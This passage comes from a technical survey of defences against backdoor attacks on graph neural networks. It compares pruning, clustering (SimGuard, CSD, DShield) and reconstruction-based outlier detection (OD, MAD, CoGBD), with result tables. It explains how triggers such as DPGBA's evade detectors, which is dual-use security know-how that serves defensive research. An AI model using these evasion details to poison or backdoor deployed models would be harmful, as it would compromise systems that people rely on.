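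The evidence on whether Prune stops DPGBA is contradictory. DPGBA's triggers resemble ordinary nodes in general, but not necessarily the nodes they attach to, so Prune might catch some of them. In *Boosting Graph Robustness*, Prune reduced the ASR to 20% on Cora and 11% on OGB-arxiv. But in experiments by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, the ASR after pruning was still 92% and 90%. Without a defence, the attack was about equally strong in both sets of experiments. Until someone explains the difference, relying on Prune against in-distribution triggers would be unwise.

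### Feature triggers

A feature trigger adds no edge for pruning to delete. Xing, Xu and colleagues developed such an attack in *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (2024). Their trigger uses feature values within the node's normal range and does not lower the node's similarity to its neighbours. When they tested low-similarity pruning on four poisoned datasets, it removed clean edges.

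Even if a feature trigger did make a node unlike its neighbours, each edge deleted from that node would give the trigger slightly more influence. In a GCN, a node's own features have weight $1/\tilde d_i$, which rises from 0.20 with four neighbours to 0.25 with three. Prune+LD could still help by discarding the poisoned node's label, but only if the node had a low-scoring edge.

*Boosting Graph Robustness* and Zhang, Lin and colleagues do not address feature triggers. Both argue that in a social network it is easier to create fake accounts and connect them to a target than to change the target's attributes. This is reasonable when the target belongs to someone else, but less convincing when an attacker wants to disguise their own account, because users can usually edit their profiles.

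### Triggers that are too similar to each other

*Boosting Graph Robustness* reports that triggers resemble each other. Its defense, SimGuard, uses this similarity, whereas Prune compares a trigger with the node it attaches to. The paper takes the trigger nodes joined directly to a poisoned node and measures each one's average cosine similarity to all the others. On Cora, the triggers of GTA and DPGBA were nearly identical, and UGBA's averages were also much higher than those of clean nodes. The triggers also had similar structure. On PubMed, every directly attached trigger node had one edge under GTA and UGBA, and three under DPGBA.

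These findings are compatible with UGBA's triggers being similar to their neighbours. Two poisoned nodes with no words in common have a cosine similarity of 0, but a vector halfway between them has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so the same trigger can be a plausible neighbour for both. The paper found that UGBA's triggers resembled distant nodes as well as their own neighbours, which is unusual for clean nodes.

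SimGuard searches the training graph in two stages. It first runs DBSCAN, a clustering method that finds groups of points packed closely together, on the node features. Clean nodes can also form tight groups, especially on OGB-arxiv, so it then checks the number of edges of each node in a cluster. If $d(u)$ is the degree of node $u$ and $\mu$ the average degree in cluster $C$, the variance is

$$\sigma^2(C)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{u\in C}\big(d(u)-\mu\big)^2.$$

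SimGuard flags the whole cluster if the number of connections per node varies by less than a small threshold, such as 0.001. In a citation graph, papers with similar words normally have different numbers of citations, while copies of one trigger usually have identical connections.

UGBA needs another test, because its triggers don't collapse into nearly identical features, and on Cora their degrees have a variance of 0.45. For the second stage, SimGuard uses an autoencoder to choose a set of nodes that are probably clean, leaving out the clusters it has already flagged. It then measures how far each node $x$ is from these $m$ reference nodes $y_i$:

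$$G(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\lVert x-y_i\rVert_1}{\lVert x\rVert_1+\lVert y_i\rVert_1}.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in a vector. SimGuard sorts the scores from high to low, finds the largest gap between consecutive scores, and flags every node above it. Unlike cosine similarity, this measure depends on how large the feature values are. If $x$ is ten times $y$, the distance is 9/11, or 0.82. UGBA's triggers have unusually large values, so this stage probably catches them because they are outliers rather than because they resemble each other. Any list of differing scores also has a largest gap, so the stage will flag at least one node even in a clean graph.

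In the main experiments, SimGuard's search found every trigger node for all four standard attacks on six graphs, and at least 93% of the nodes it flagged were triggers. The final attack success rate was below 10% in every case except DPGBA on Flickr, where it was 86%. These rates also depend on a second detector that SimGuard uses at test time.

The search found all the triggers on Flickr, even though the result looks like a failure. The paper attributes a similar result on Flickr to the model's low accuracy, which puts many nodes in the target class even without an attack. The ASR was only 87% with no defence, so the trigger itself can have had little effect, and this test provides almost no evidence about the defence.

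SimGuard's detection also depends on its DBSCAN settings. It normally requires ten nodes for a dense group, the same as the number of triggers in the smallest Cora test, so an attacker who used fewer might escape the first stage. In tests of other settings, the search still found all the triggers, but in the worst case little more than a quarter of the nodes it flagged were triggers.

The paper also tested attacks designed to make their triggers less alike, on three graphs at three strengths. SimGuard found at least 96.8% of the trigger nodes in every test and reduced the ASR to 5.7% or less in eight of the nine. In the other test, on Cora, the ASR remained at 81.8%. At the strongest setting on Cora, the attack's ASR fell to 59.4% even without a defence. This suggests that current trigger generators have difficulty producing varied triggers that still work, although the paper suggests that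 stronger generators are a promising direction for future attacks.

### When each comparison works

Prune can detect a single trigger if it differs from its neighbour more than most connected nodes differ from each other. SimGuard's clustering needs several triggers but does not depend on homophily, so it could work on a graph where dissimilar nodes normally connect. Both methods can detect GTA because its triggers differ from their neighbours and resemble each other. Prune would more easily find a few varied triggers with unusual features, while SimGuard would more easily find many copies of a trigger that looks like a plausible neighbour.

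Clustering can also produce false positives. Real networks can contain harmless near-duplicate nodes, such as accounts created from one template or repeated product listings, and these may have the same number of edges as well as the same features. SimGuard would flag them, but Prune would keep their edges as long as the nodes resembled their neighbours.

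## Outlier detection by reconstruction error

Prune compares a node with its neighbours, so it misses triggers that resemble the nodes they attach to. Outlier detection compares each node with the data as a whole, so the two tests can give different results. If a paper on beetles cites a paper on bridges, the two neighbours are dissimilar, but neither is an outlier in a graph with thousands of papers on each subject. UGBA's triggers are similar to their neighbours but are outliers because their feature values are unusually large.

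### Graph autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses its input into a short vector, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the input from that vector. In a graph autoencoder the encoder is a GNN, so the short vector for a node carries information about its neighbours as well as its own features. DOMINANT, an outlier detector that Ding and colleagues published in 2019, rebuilds both the features and the edges. Training minimises

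$$(1-\gamma)\,\lVert A-\hat A\rVert_F^2+\gamma\,\lVert X-\hat X\rVert_F^2 .$$

$A$ and $X$ are the real adjacency and feature matrices, $\hat A$ and $\hat X$ are the rebuilt ones, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the features count relative to the edges. After training, the reconstruction error of node $i$ comes from its own rows $a_i$ and $x_i$ of the two matrices:

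$$r_i=(1-\gamma)\,\lVert a_i-\hat a_i\rVert_2+\gamma\,\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert_2 .$$

The short vectors cannot encode every detail of every node, so the network learns the patterns that most nodes share and reconstructs the rest poorly. Unlike cosine similarity, the error also depends on the magnitude of the features. If the decoder returns an ordinary vector $x$ for a trigger whose real features are $10x$, the feature error is nine times the length of $x$.

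### The OD defence

Zhang and Dai based their defence, OD, on the autoencoder DOMINANT. They train the autoencoder on the poisoned graph, delete the 3% of nodes with the highest reconstruction error, and train the GNN on the remaining graph. They also apply the same threshold to incoming nodes at test time, so the reported attack success rate (ASR) reflects filtering both before training and at test time.

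The table gives the ASR in per cent without a defence and with OD. Each figure is an average over three types of GNN, with five runs of each.

| Graph | SBA | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 45.3 → 44.1 | 91.6 → 0 | 95.1 → 0 | 96.7 → 93.9 |
| PubMed | 34.4 → 33.5 | 88.1 → 0 | 92.5 → 0 | 92.6 → 91.8 |
| Flickr | 0 → 0 | 88.6 → 0 | 94.9 → 0 | 96.4 → 94.8 |
| OGB-arxiv | 43.4 → 42.3 | 92.5 → 0 | 98.2 → 0 | 95.1 → 92.4 |

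OD reduced the success rate of GTA and UGBA to zero, but had almost no effect on DPGBA or on the SBA variant that copies the mean and spread of the clean features. The zeros are lower than expected, because a model that is 85% accurate on PubMed should put a few ordinary nodes in the target class by mistake, even with every trigger gone. The scoring may count any deleted trigger as a failed attack, which would explain the zeros.

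With OD, clean accuracy on graphs with no attack fell by only 0.1 points on Cora, PubMed and OGB-arxiv and rose by 0.2 on Flickr. Computation is a bigger obstacle because DOMINANT rebuilds the whole adjacency matrix, which has more than 18 billion entries for OGB-arxiv's training graph of about 135,000 nodes.

### Choosing the cutoff

The autoencoder only ranks the nodes, so the defender still has to decide how many to delete. The right number depends on how many trigger nodes there are. In Zhang and Dai's experiments, trigger nodes made up between 0.7% and 1.4% of each training graph, so deleting the top-ranked 3% could remove all of them. A defender who doesn't know the share of trigger nodes can't check whether a cutoff is large enough.

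OD can let attacks through when the margin is smaller. In a later test, *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* ran OD against the same attacks with 40 poisoned nodes on Cora instead of 10, and 160 on PubMed instead of 40. GTA then succeeded on 60% of nodes on Cora and 40% on PubMed, and UGBA succeeded on 23% on PubMed. With three nodes per trigger, Cora contained 120 trigger nodes, but 3% of the graph is at most 85 nodes. PubMed contained 480, which nearly fills a 3% cutoff based on the training graph alone. On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, where triggers still made up about 1% of the nodes or fewer, OD again reduced the success rates of both attacks to almost zero.

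If the researchers kept OD's original 3% cutoff, this pattern suggests that the cutoff failed rather than the error score. UGBA on Cora is an exception, with an ASR of zero despite the 120 trigger nodes. OD may have needed to delete only the 40 nodes that each join a trigger to its poisoned node.

A defender who knows that some nodes are clean could instead set the threshold from their errors, such as at the error that 99% of them stay below. The number of deleted nodes would then rise and fall with the number of triggers. Without known clean nodes or a known contamination rate, the defender has to guess the cutoff. The accuracy figures above suggest that guessing too high is safer than guessing too low, at least on these four graphs.

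### Triggers with ordinary reconstruction errors

A threshold low enough for OD to catch DPGBA's triggers would also delete a large part of the graph. Zhang and Dai plotted reconstruction errors on Flickr and OGB-arxiv and found that the triggers' errors were close to the average for clean nodes. They report that the triggers also evaded several more advanced outlier detectors. When Zhang and Dai disabled the part of the attack that keeps its features ordinary, OD removed nearly all the triggers. This is good evidence that DPGBA evades OD because its features are ordinary, rather than because of some other difference from UGBA.

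Even a detector that found every trigger in the training data would not fully stop the attack. Zhang, Lin and colleagues deleted all DPGBA triggers from the training data, trained a GCN on the clean remainder, and attached triggers to test nodes. The attack still succeeded on 34.7% of nodes on Cora, compared with 14.3% by chance, and on 5.4% on OGB-arxiv, compared with 2.5% by chance. The triggers resemble the usual neighbours of the target class, so even a model trained on clean data tends to assign nodes carrying them to that class. A defender therefore needs to screen test nodes as well, or train the model so that such triggers don't change its predictions.

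### Adding embeddings and class probabilities

A trigger with an ordinary reconstruction error may still be unusual in some other way. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks*, compared trigger nodes with normal nodes on PubMed and found differences in their features, in their representations inside a trained GNN (their embeddings), and in the probabilities the GNN gave to each class. They argue that the small networks attackers use to generate triggers cannot produce entirely natural feature values. Their defence, MAD (multidimensional anomaly detection), has no autoencoder. It trains GNNs on the poisoned graph and measures three things:

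- **Spread of feature values.** For a node with $d$ features and mean value $\mu_i$, MAD computes the standard deviation $\sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_j(x_{ij}-\mu_i)^2}$ and flags the nodes with the highest values.
- **Distance between embeddings.** For each edge, MAD computes $\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert_2$, the distance between the embeddings of its two nodes, and flags the longest edges.
- **Certainty of the prediction.** MAD computes the entropy $-\sum_c p_{ic}\ln p_{ic}$ of a node's class probabilities and flags the nodes with the lowest values. With three classes, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, while 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90. A trigger should make the model unusually certain of the target class.

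Each test flags the most extreme 3% on Cora and PubMed and the most extreme 1% on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. MAD deletes every flagged node and edge, so on the two smaller graphs it can delete up to 6% of the nodes and 3% of the edges.

Zhao and colleagues tested MAD against GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and a clean-label version of UGBA, with 10 to 160 poisoned nodes. GTA and UGBA succeeded on at most 3.8% of nodes. The table gives the ASR for the other two attacks with no defence, with OD and with MAD.

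| Graph | DPGBA | Clean-label UGBA |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.7 → 93.9 → 0.5 | 86.1 → 6.0 → 3.8 |
| PubMed | 91.9 → 91.8 → 0.7 | 82.5 → 3.8 → 0.3 |
| Flickr | 96.4 → 94.8 → 0 | 99.6 → 0 → 0 |
| OGB-arxiv | 93.9 → 92.4 → 0.01 | 78.6 → 0.2 → 0.3 |

MAD improves on OD mainly against DPGBA. OD already did well against the clean-label attack, probably because it can detect UGBA's large feature values whatever the labels are. Clean accuracy stayed within half a point of the undefended model's in most cases, and the largest loss was 1.5 points, under the clean-label attack on OGB-arxiv.

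The OD column is weak independent confirmation because its DPGBA figures probably come from Zhang and Dai's earlier paper. The two sets of figures match to the first decimal place on all four graphs, even though the new experiments poisoned far fewer nodes on Flickr and OGB-arxiv.

Zhao and colleagues found that each test alone greatly reduced DPGBA's ASR, although embedding distance left it at about 15% on OGB-arxiv. On PubMed, MAD kept the ASR at 1.3% or less when the trigger size changed from one node to five, or the number of poisoned nodes from 20 to 60. The thresholds had a larger effect. The ASR rose sharply when the threshold on feature spread exceeded 0.018 on Cora or 0.05 on Flickr, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues recommend tuning the thresholds for each dataset, but a defender cannot measure the ASR without the trigger and cannot tell from clean accuracy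 that a threshold is wrong.

None of the four attacks used a feature trigger, and none was designed to evade MAD's three tests. DPGBA evades OD because it trains against an outlier detector. An attacker could presumably also train against a test of the spread of feature values, so the near-zero results show that MAD detects existing triggers, not that in-distribution triggers are detectable in general.

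### Predicting a node from its neighbourhood

CoGBD, the defence in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (May 2026), keeps the autoencoder but changes what it reconstructs. The idea is that any trigger, whether it adds nodes or only changes features, makes a node fit its surroundings less well. The paper measures this fit as the cosine similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours, which it calls feature-based homophily.

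On OGB-arxiv, the average was 0.83 for clean nodes, 0.53 for nodes poisoned by DPGBA and 0.09 for DPGBA's triggers. SPEAR, a feature trigger, changes about 2% of a node's features. Nodes poisoned by SPEAR averaged 0.09 on OGB-arxiv, against 0.81 for clean nodes. The gap was much smaller for UGBA's triggers, which averaged 0.80 on OGB-arxiv, and for SPEAR on Flickr, where poisoned nodes averaged 0.31 and clean nodes 0.32.

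The paper also offers a proof that every effective attack lowers this similarity on average. For attacks that add edges, the proof assumes that the added neighbours reduce the similarity, which is most of the conclusion. For feature triggers, it assumes that the target class conflicts with the node's neighbourhood. That is doubtful in a clean-label attack, where the node already belongs to the target class, and the experiments do not include a clean-label attack. The measured similarities are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

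CoGBD's autoencoder has a two-layer GCN as its encoder and two decoders. One decoder predicts a node's own features, $\hat x_i$, and the other predicts the combined features of its neighbours, $\hat m_i$, whose true value is $m_i$. The reconstruction error is

$$e_i=\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert m_i-\hat m_i\rVert_2^2+\beta\lVert x_i-\hat m_i\rVert_2^2 .$$

The last term is large when a node differs from the neighbourhood that the model predicts for it. CoGBD never rebuilds the adjacency matrix, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of nodes and edges rather than the square of the number of nodes.

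By default, CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the highest error. If a flagged node has no label, CoGBD treats it as a possible trigger node and deletes its edges. If it has a label, CoGBD treats it as a possible poisoned node and keeps it, but changes its role in training. Each labelled node receives a suspicion score between 0 and 1,

$$s_i=\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{e_i-\mu_e}{\tau\,\sigma_e}\right),$$

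where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors and $\tau$ controls how sharply the score rises. (The published equation has a minus sign before the fraction, which would give the strangest nodes the lowest scores and contradicts the paper's own explanation.) The GNN then minimises

$$\sum_{i\in\mathcal V_L}(1-s_i)^a\,\ell_i\;-\;\lambda\sum_{i\in\mathcal V_S}s_i^{\,b}\,\ell_i ,$$

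where $\ell_i$ is the usual loss on node $i$, $\mathcal V_L$ the labelled nodes, $\mathcal V_S$ the flagged ones among them, and $a$ and $b$ fixed exponents. The first sum gives suspicious labels less influence. The second trains the model against the labels of flagged nodes, so that it learns not to give the target class when it meets a trigger. This addresses the problem that Zhang, Lin and colleagues found with DPGBA, whose triggers can fool a model trained on clean data.

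The table gives the ASR with no defence, then with OD, then with CoGBD, in the paper's own experiments.

| Attack | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 99.8 → 59.6 → 0 | 97.4 → 40.0 → 0.9 | 100 → 0 → 0 | 92.7 → 0 → 0 |
| UGBA | 99.6 → 0 → 0 | 99.5 → 23.5 → 1.1 | 98.8 → 0 → 0 | 99.1 → 0.04 → 2.9 |
| DPGBA | 96.6 → 94.1 → 0 | 99.0 → 99.6 → 0 | 100 → 99.3 → 0 | 96.8 → 96.9 → 0.1 |
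| SPEAR | 97.3 → 99.4 → 0 | 92.8 → 90.0 → 7.3 | 100 → 90.4 → 0 | 96.6 → 72.6 → 0 |

Clean accuracy was never more than one point below that of the undefended GCN, and on Cora it was up to 2.3 points higher. With two other types of GNN as the final model, the ASR was at most 7.5%.

The neighbourhood terms account for much of the improvement over OD. On OGB-arxiv, removing either one raised DPGBA's ASR from almost zero to about 79%. Against SPEAR, the ASR stayed below 1% when any one of CoGBD's three terms was removed.

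CoGBD can also work when it misses triggers. With a 1% cutoff on OGB-arxiv, it found only 18% of DPGBA's trigger nodes and 53% of the poisoned nodes, yet the attack success rate was zero. Setting the cutoff too high did more harm in one case, where GTA had a 24% success rate when CoGBD flagged 10% of nodes.

For UGBA on Cora, the paper reports finding 80% of the 40 poisoned nodes and 71% of the 120 trigger nodes, or 117 nodes in all, but its stated default cutoff of 3% allows only about 85. Either that test used a larger cutoff or the figures contain an error.

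### Unusual but honest nodes

Zhang and Dai acknowledge that the benchmark graphs contain clean nodes at the edges of the feature distribution. These are outliers too, and a fixed cutoff guarantees that OD will delete some of them. On PubMed, OD deleted 3% of the training graph, or about 480 nodes. The attack added only 120 trigger nodes, so at least three-quarters of the deleted nodes were clean, even if OD found every trigger.

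MAD's test of feature spread would tend to delete honest papers with very short word lists if each document's word counts are scaled to sum to one, as researchers often do. On Cora, a document with 20 of the listed words then has a standard deviation of about 0.006, while one with only two has about 0.019. MAD's entropy test has the opposite bias and tends to delete honest nodes that are especially easy for the model to classify.

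The small changes in accuracy are only partial evidence that deleting outliers is harmless. Deleting 3% of the nodes may barely change average accuracy, even if the model gets much worse at classifying nodes like the deleted ones. If it misclassified every node in a class that makes up 1% of the graph, overall accuracy would fall by only about one percentage point. All three papers measure clean accuracy over the whole test set, so their results can't show whether this happened. The risk is greatest when the unusual nodes are the important ones. Banks use outlier detection to look for money laundering, so a bank that deletes its most unusual accounts before training a fraud detector may delete the examples of fraud that the detector needs to learn from.

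CoGBD reduces the influence of suspect nodes instead of deleting them. This soft weighting protects accuracy more than it improves security. The best evidence is a test on OGB-arxiv that treated all flagged labelled nodes the same, without weighting them individually. Clean accuracy was 1.8 to 4.6 points lower than with the weights, depending on the attack, while the ASR stayed below 5% either way.

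The paper also trained CoGBD on graphs with all the triggers removed. Its accuracy was within one percentage point of an ordinary GCN's on all four datasets: 83.6% against 83.9% on Cora, 84.3% against 85.2% on PubMed, 44.7% against 45.1% on Flickr, and 65.4% against 65.2% on OGB-arxiv. The paper attributes this to errors differing little between nodes on a clean graph, which makes the weights nearly equal. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, which divides by the standard deviation of the errors. If $\tau$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 1, a node one standard deviation above the mean has a weight of 0.12 and a node one below has 0.88, however small the standard deviation is. The accuracy figures are reassuring, but it remains uncertain why they are so close to the GCN's.

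The weighting also nearly deletes nodes that really are unusual. With the same settings, a node two standard deviations above the mean has a weight of 0.02. If CoGBD flags the node, the second sum also trains the model against the node's label, even when that label is correct. Unlabelled suspect nodes lose their edges outright, and most nodes in these graphs are unlabelled.

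## Clustering nodes to find triggers

SimGuard's first stage detects triggers by their similarity to each other, rather than by testing nodes or edges individually. Suppose 40 fake accounts in a social network each have an ordinary age, number of posts and number of friends. No account is an outlier, but if all 40 have nearly the same combination of values, they form a dense group that would rarely arise by chance. Other clustering defences also search for such groups, assuming that trigger nodes, or the poisoned nodes that carry them, differ as a group from the clean nodes around them.

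CSD compares nodes of one type to find trigger nodes. DShield compares labelled nodes within one class to find poisoned nodes, using two trained models instead of the raw features. LoSplit clusters nodes by their training losses.

### Activation clustering on images

The method comes from image classification. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) argued that a poisoned network gives clean and poisoned images the same label for different reasons. It recognises a real speed-limit sign by its usual features, but assigns a stop sign to that class because of a trigger sticker. This difference should be visible in the activations, the values in the network's last hidden layer.

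The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records the activations of every training image, and reduces them to fewer dimensions. Within each class, k-means splits the images into two clusters by repeatedly assigning each image to the nearer of two centres and moving the centres, until the clusters stop changing. In the 2018 experiments, more than 99% of poisoned images ended up in a different cluster from the clean ones.

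However, k-means returns two clusters even when a class is clean, so the defender still has to check whether one is poisoned. The simplest check is to compare their sizes. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, so a very uneven split is suspicious. Another check is the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. A slower check is to retrain the network without the suspicious cluster and then use it to classify that cluster's images. If 14 images get their listed label and 4 get the most common other label, the ratio is 14/4 = 3.5 and the cluster is probably clean. A ratio below 1 suggests that the cluster is poisoned.

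Later work found cases where these checks fail. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that a subtle trigger, such as a single changed pixel, may not separate poisoned images from clean ones in the network's representations. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that silhouette scores for clean sets of images overlapped with those for sets containing triggers, and many clean sets scored higher. These networks had not learned the triggers from poisoned training data, which made this a hard test for the method.

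### CSD: clustering nodes of the same type

Prune and OD are both awkward to use on heterogeneous graphs. Prune relies on cosine similarity, which means little between nodes with different kinds of features, such as an author and a paper. OD needs a separate autoencoder for each node type and a guess at the contamination rate. *HeteroHBA* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposed Cluster-based Structural Defense (CSD) to avoid these problems. The paper mainly presents an attack on heterogeneous graphs and introduces CSD as a baseline defense to test the attack against.

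CSD takes each node type separately and reduces its features to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the nodes vary most. It splits the nodes into two clusters with k-means and measures how far apart the clusters are:

$$R=\frac{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_2}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2}.$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the centres of the clusters, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their radii, each the root-mean-square distance of a cluster's nodes from its centre. For example, if the centres are 10 units apart and the radii are 2 and 1, $R$ is 3.3. If $R$ exceeds 2, CSD treats the smaller cluster as trigger nodes and deletes all their edges. Otherwise it leaves that node type unchanged.

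K-means always returns two clusters, even when the nodes have no distinct subgroups, but the cutoff of 2 handles this fairly well. If the nodes vary in one direction and follow a normal distribution, k-means cuts the distribution in half and $R$ is about 1.3. If they are evenly spread in that direction, $R$ is about 1.7. Variation in other directions widens both clusters and lowers $R$ further, so CSD should leave a node type alone if it has no distinct subgroups.

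A small group of triggers is harder to find. k-means chooses the split that most reduces the squared distances of nodes from their centres, and cutting a large honest group in half can achieve more than separating a few distant nodes. If the honest nodes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, k-means isolates $m$ triggers at distance $D$ from $n$ honest nodes roughly when

$$mD^2>0.64\,n s^2 .$$

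$D$ must be at least 3.6 standard deviations when there is one trigger for every 20 honest nodes, and about 8 when there is one for every 100. Triggers closer than this end up inside one half of the honest group, where CSD is unlikely to detect them.

CSD's second stage relabels any classified node that was connected to a suspected trigger, giving it the most common label among the $k$ nodes of its own type with the most similar features. Prune+LD would ignore the node's label. Replacing the label keeps the node as a training example, but a false alarm may replace a correct label with a wrong one. This is a real risk on IMDB, a film database with three classes, where even the best of three undefended models classified only 79% of films correctly using both features and edges. The published procedure also counts the original labels of other suspected victims, although these should be few if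 poisoning is rare.

HeteroHBA remained effective against this defence, as it did against pruning and OD, with an ASR of 81–100% under CSD. On the academic networks ACM and DBLP, the ASR was identical with and without CSD for every model and target class, most likely because $R$ never exceeded 2 and CSD left the graph unchanged. HeteroHBA's triggers follow the same feature distribution as ordinary nodes of their type. When Gao and colleagues removed the parts of the attack responsible for this, the triggers formed a compact group far from the ordinary nodes, and the ASR under CSD fell sharply. CSD therefore depends on triggers being distant from ordinary nodes as well as similar to each other.

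### DShield: semantic drift and attribute over-emphasis

DShield checks whether a node conflicts with its label, so it can in principle detect a poisoned node whose trigger has ordinary features. Yu and colleagues based it on two traces, one left by dirty-label attacks and the other by clean-label attacks.

Semantic drift is the mismatch between a poisoned node's label and the class that its features and edges suggest. To observe it, Yu and colleagues trained two GNNs on a poisoned copy of Cora, one with the labels and one without. The poisoned nodes were close to clean nodes of the target class in the first model but far from them in the second. Training with the labels had led the first model to group nodes that had little else in common. The pattern appeared in all five dirty-label attacks they plotted.

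Clean-label attacks cause no such mismatch. Those that alter node features instead cause attribute over-emphasis, meaning that the model relies too heavily on the altered features. Yu and colleagues tested two such attacks, GCBA and PerCBA, and found that the features that most influenced the model were very similar across the poisoned nodes.

Most of this evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, which can distort the distances between groups. Yu and colleagues also compared the distances directly for six attacks on Cora and again found a clear gap between poisoned and clean nodes.

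### Training with and without labels

DShield first trains an ordinary GNN on the poisoned graph with all its labels. This model will probably contain the backdoor, which DShield needs for the comparison.

The second model learns without labels. DShield makes two altered copies of the graph by removing some edges and setting some feature values to zero. It trains the model to give the same node similar representations in both copies and different nodes different representations. This can wrongly push apart nodes of the same class, so the model is also trained to rebuild each node's features from a partly masked representation. When Yu and colleagues left out this second task, UGBA's success rate under DShield on Cora rose from 1.3% to 63.8%.

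The attacker's labels can still influence the second model, because DShield uses the first model to decide which edges and features are important enough to keep in the copies. Removing edges and features at random would avoid this, but in the paper's tests UGBA then succeeded on 96.2% of OGB-arxiv nodes. On Cora it succeeded on 63.8%. That result and its standard deviation are identical to those reported for Cora without the rebuilding task, so one of the two Cora figures may be a copying error.

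### The two distance matrices

DShield next compares every pair of labelled nodes within each class. Let $f_i$ be node $i$'s representation in the model trained with labels and $g_i$ its representation in the other model. The semantic matrix has the entries

$$D^{s}_{ij}=\max\left(\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert_2^2-\lVert f_i-f_j\rVert_2^2,\;0\right).$$

An entry in the matrix is large when two nodes are far apart in the model that doesn't use labels but close together in the one that does. For example, a poisoned node and an honest one might have squared distances of 9 and 1, giving an entry of 8, while two honest nodes might have squared distances of 2 and 1, giving an entry of 1. The published equations don't put the two models on the same scale, so a model that produces larger values throughout could change the matrix even without a backdoor.

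The second matrix, $D^a$, compares the features that influence the first model's predictions. DShield calculates how much the loss changes with each feature and sets the values of unhelpful features to zero. (The published rule keeps features whose increase would raise the loss. These would normally count against the label, so the sign may be an error.) It then uses UMAP to compress the result into a few dimensions, while trying to preserve which nodes are close together, and measures the squared distances between nodes. Without UMAP, GCBA's success rate on Cora rose from 1.1% to 74.5%. On OGB-arxiv, which has far fewer features, it rose only from zero to 4.9%.

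The defender doesn't know whether the attack changed labels or features, so DShield combines the matrices according to the standard deviations $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_a$ of their entries:

$$D=\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_s+\sigma_a}D^s+\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_s+\sigma_a}D^a .$$

This weighting assumes that the matrix with more variation contains more information about the attack. With standard deviations of 3 and 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. But standard deviation also depends on scale. If every entry in $D^a$ were ten times larger, its weight would rise from 0.25 to 0.77 and it would dominate the result, even though it contained no new information.

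### Finding the honest majority

DShield runs HDBSCAN on the combined matrix. HDBSCAN is a variant of the DBSCAN method that SimGuard uses. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN can leave nodes outside every cluster as outliers, and it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. DShield sets the minimum cluster size to just over half of the nodes in the class. If a class has 80 labelled nodes, a cluster needs at least 41.

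Two clusters cannot both contain more than half of the nodes, so HDBSCAN can find at most one cluster that large. DShield assumes that this cluster is honest (the honest-majority assumption) and treats all nodes outside it as suspicious. It therefore mainly searches for similar honest nodes, and the poisoned nodes do not have to form their own cluster.

Every class may have some suspicious nodes, including clean classes, and deleting them all would waste good training data. DShield therefore tries to identify the target class. It trains another model to classify the presumed honest nodes well and the suspicious ones badly, then calculates a score $s_y$ for each class $y$: the average squared distance of its suspicious nodes from the centre of its honest nodes. A class is a probable target if its score is unusual:

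$$\frac{|s_y-\operatorname{median}(s)|}{\operatorname{median}_c\,|s_c-\operatorname{median}(s)|}>\beta .$$

The published version has the inequality reversed, which contradicts the paper's explanation that a very large $\beta$ would identify no class. Suppose seven classes score 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6, 2.9 and 9.0. The median is 2.5, and the median distance from it is 0.3. The last class is 6.5 above the median, so its ratio is about 22, and no other ratio exceeds 1.7. The example settings published with the code use a cutoff of 2.5.

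This test needs several classes. With two, both scores are equally far from the median, so both ratios are always 1 and the test never identifies a target at a cutoff of 2.5. With three, the highest ratio is the larger distance from the median divided by the smaller, which can easily exceed 2.5 in a clean graph. Yu and colleagues adapted DShield to graph classification and reduced the ASR to 4.3% or less on PROTEINS. That dataset has two classes, so the adapted version presumably used another cutoff or rule.

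DShield returns suspicious nodes in the other classes to the clean set. It then trains the final model on the clean set, with a penalty for learning from the nodes still flagged as suspicious.

### Results across attacks

The best-known result is for UGBA on Cora, where DShield reduced the ASR to 1.33%, compared with 54.47% for Prune, the next-best defence. Clean accuracy was 82.15% with DShield and 83.03% without a defence. Dai and colleagues measured a much higher ASR for Prune in the same case, 98.9%. The size of DShield's lead therefore depends on the experiment, but this hardly matters because DShield's own ASR is so low.

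Yu and colleagues tested ten dirty-label and two clean-label attacks on node classification. The table gives the ASR (%) on a GCN, with no defence and with DShield, for seven of the dirty-label attacks and both clean-label ones.

| Attack | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 53.1 → 1.3 | 62.8 → 35.9 | 98.9 → 0 | 84.8 → 0 |
| GTA | 96.2 → 0.7 | 96.5 → 0.7 | 95.2 → 0.5 | 52.1 → 0.9 |
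| UGBA | 97.5 → 1.3 | 93.3 → 2.2 | 94.8 → 3.5 | 99.4 → 0 |
| DPGBA | 96.2 → 2.7 | 87.4 → 0 | 19.9 → 0.3 | not reported |
| EBA | 71.8 → 3.0 | 84.8 → 2.8 | 56.9 → 0 | 81.2 → 0 |
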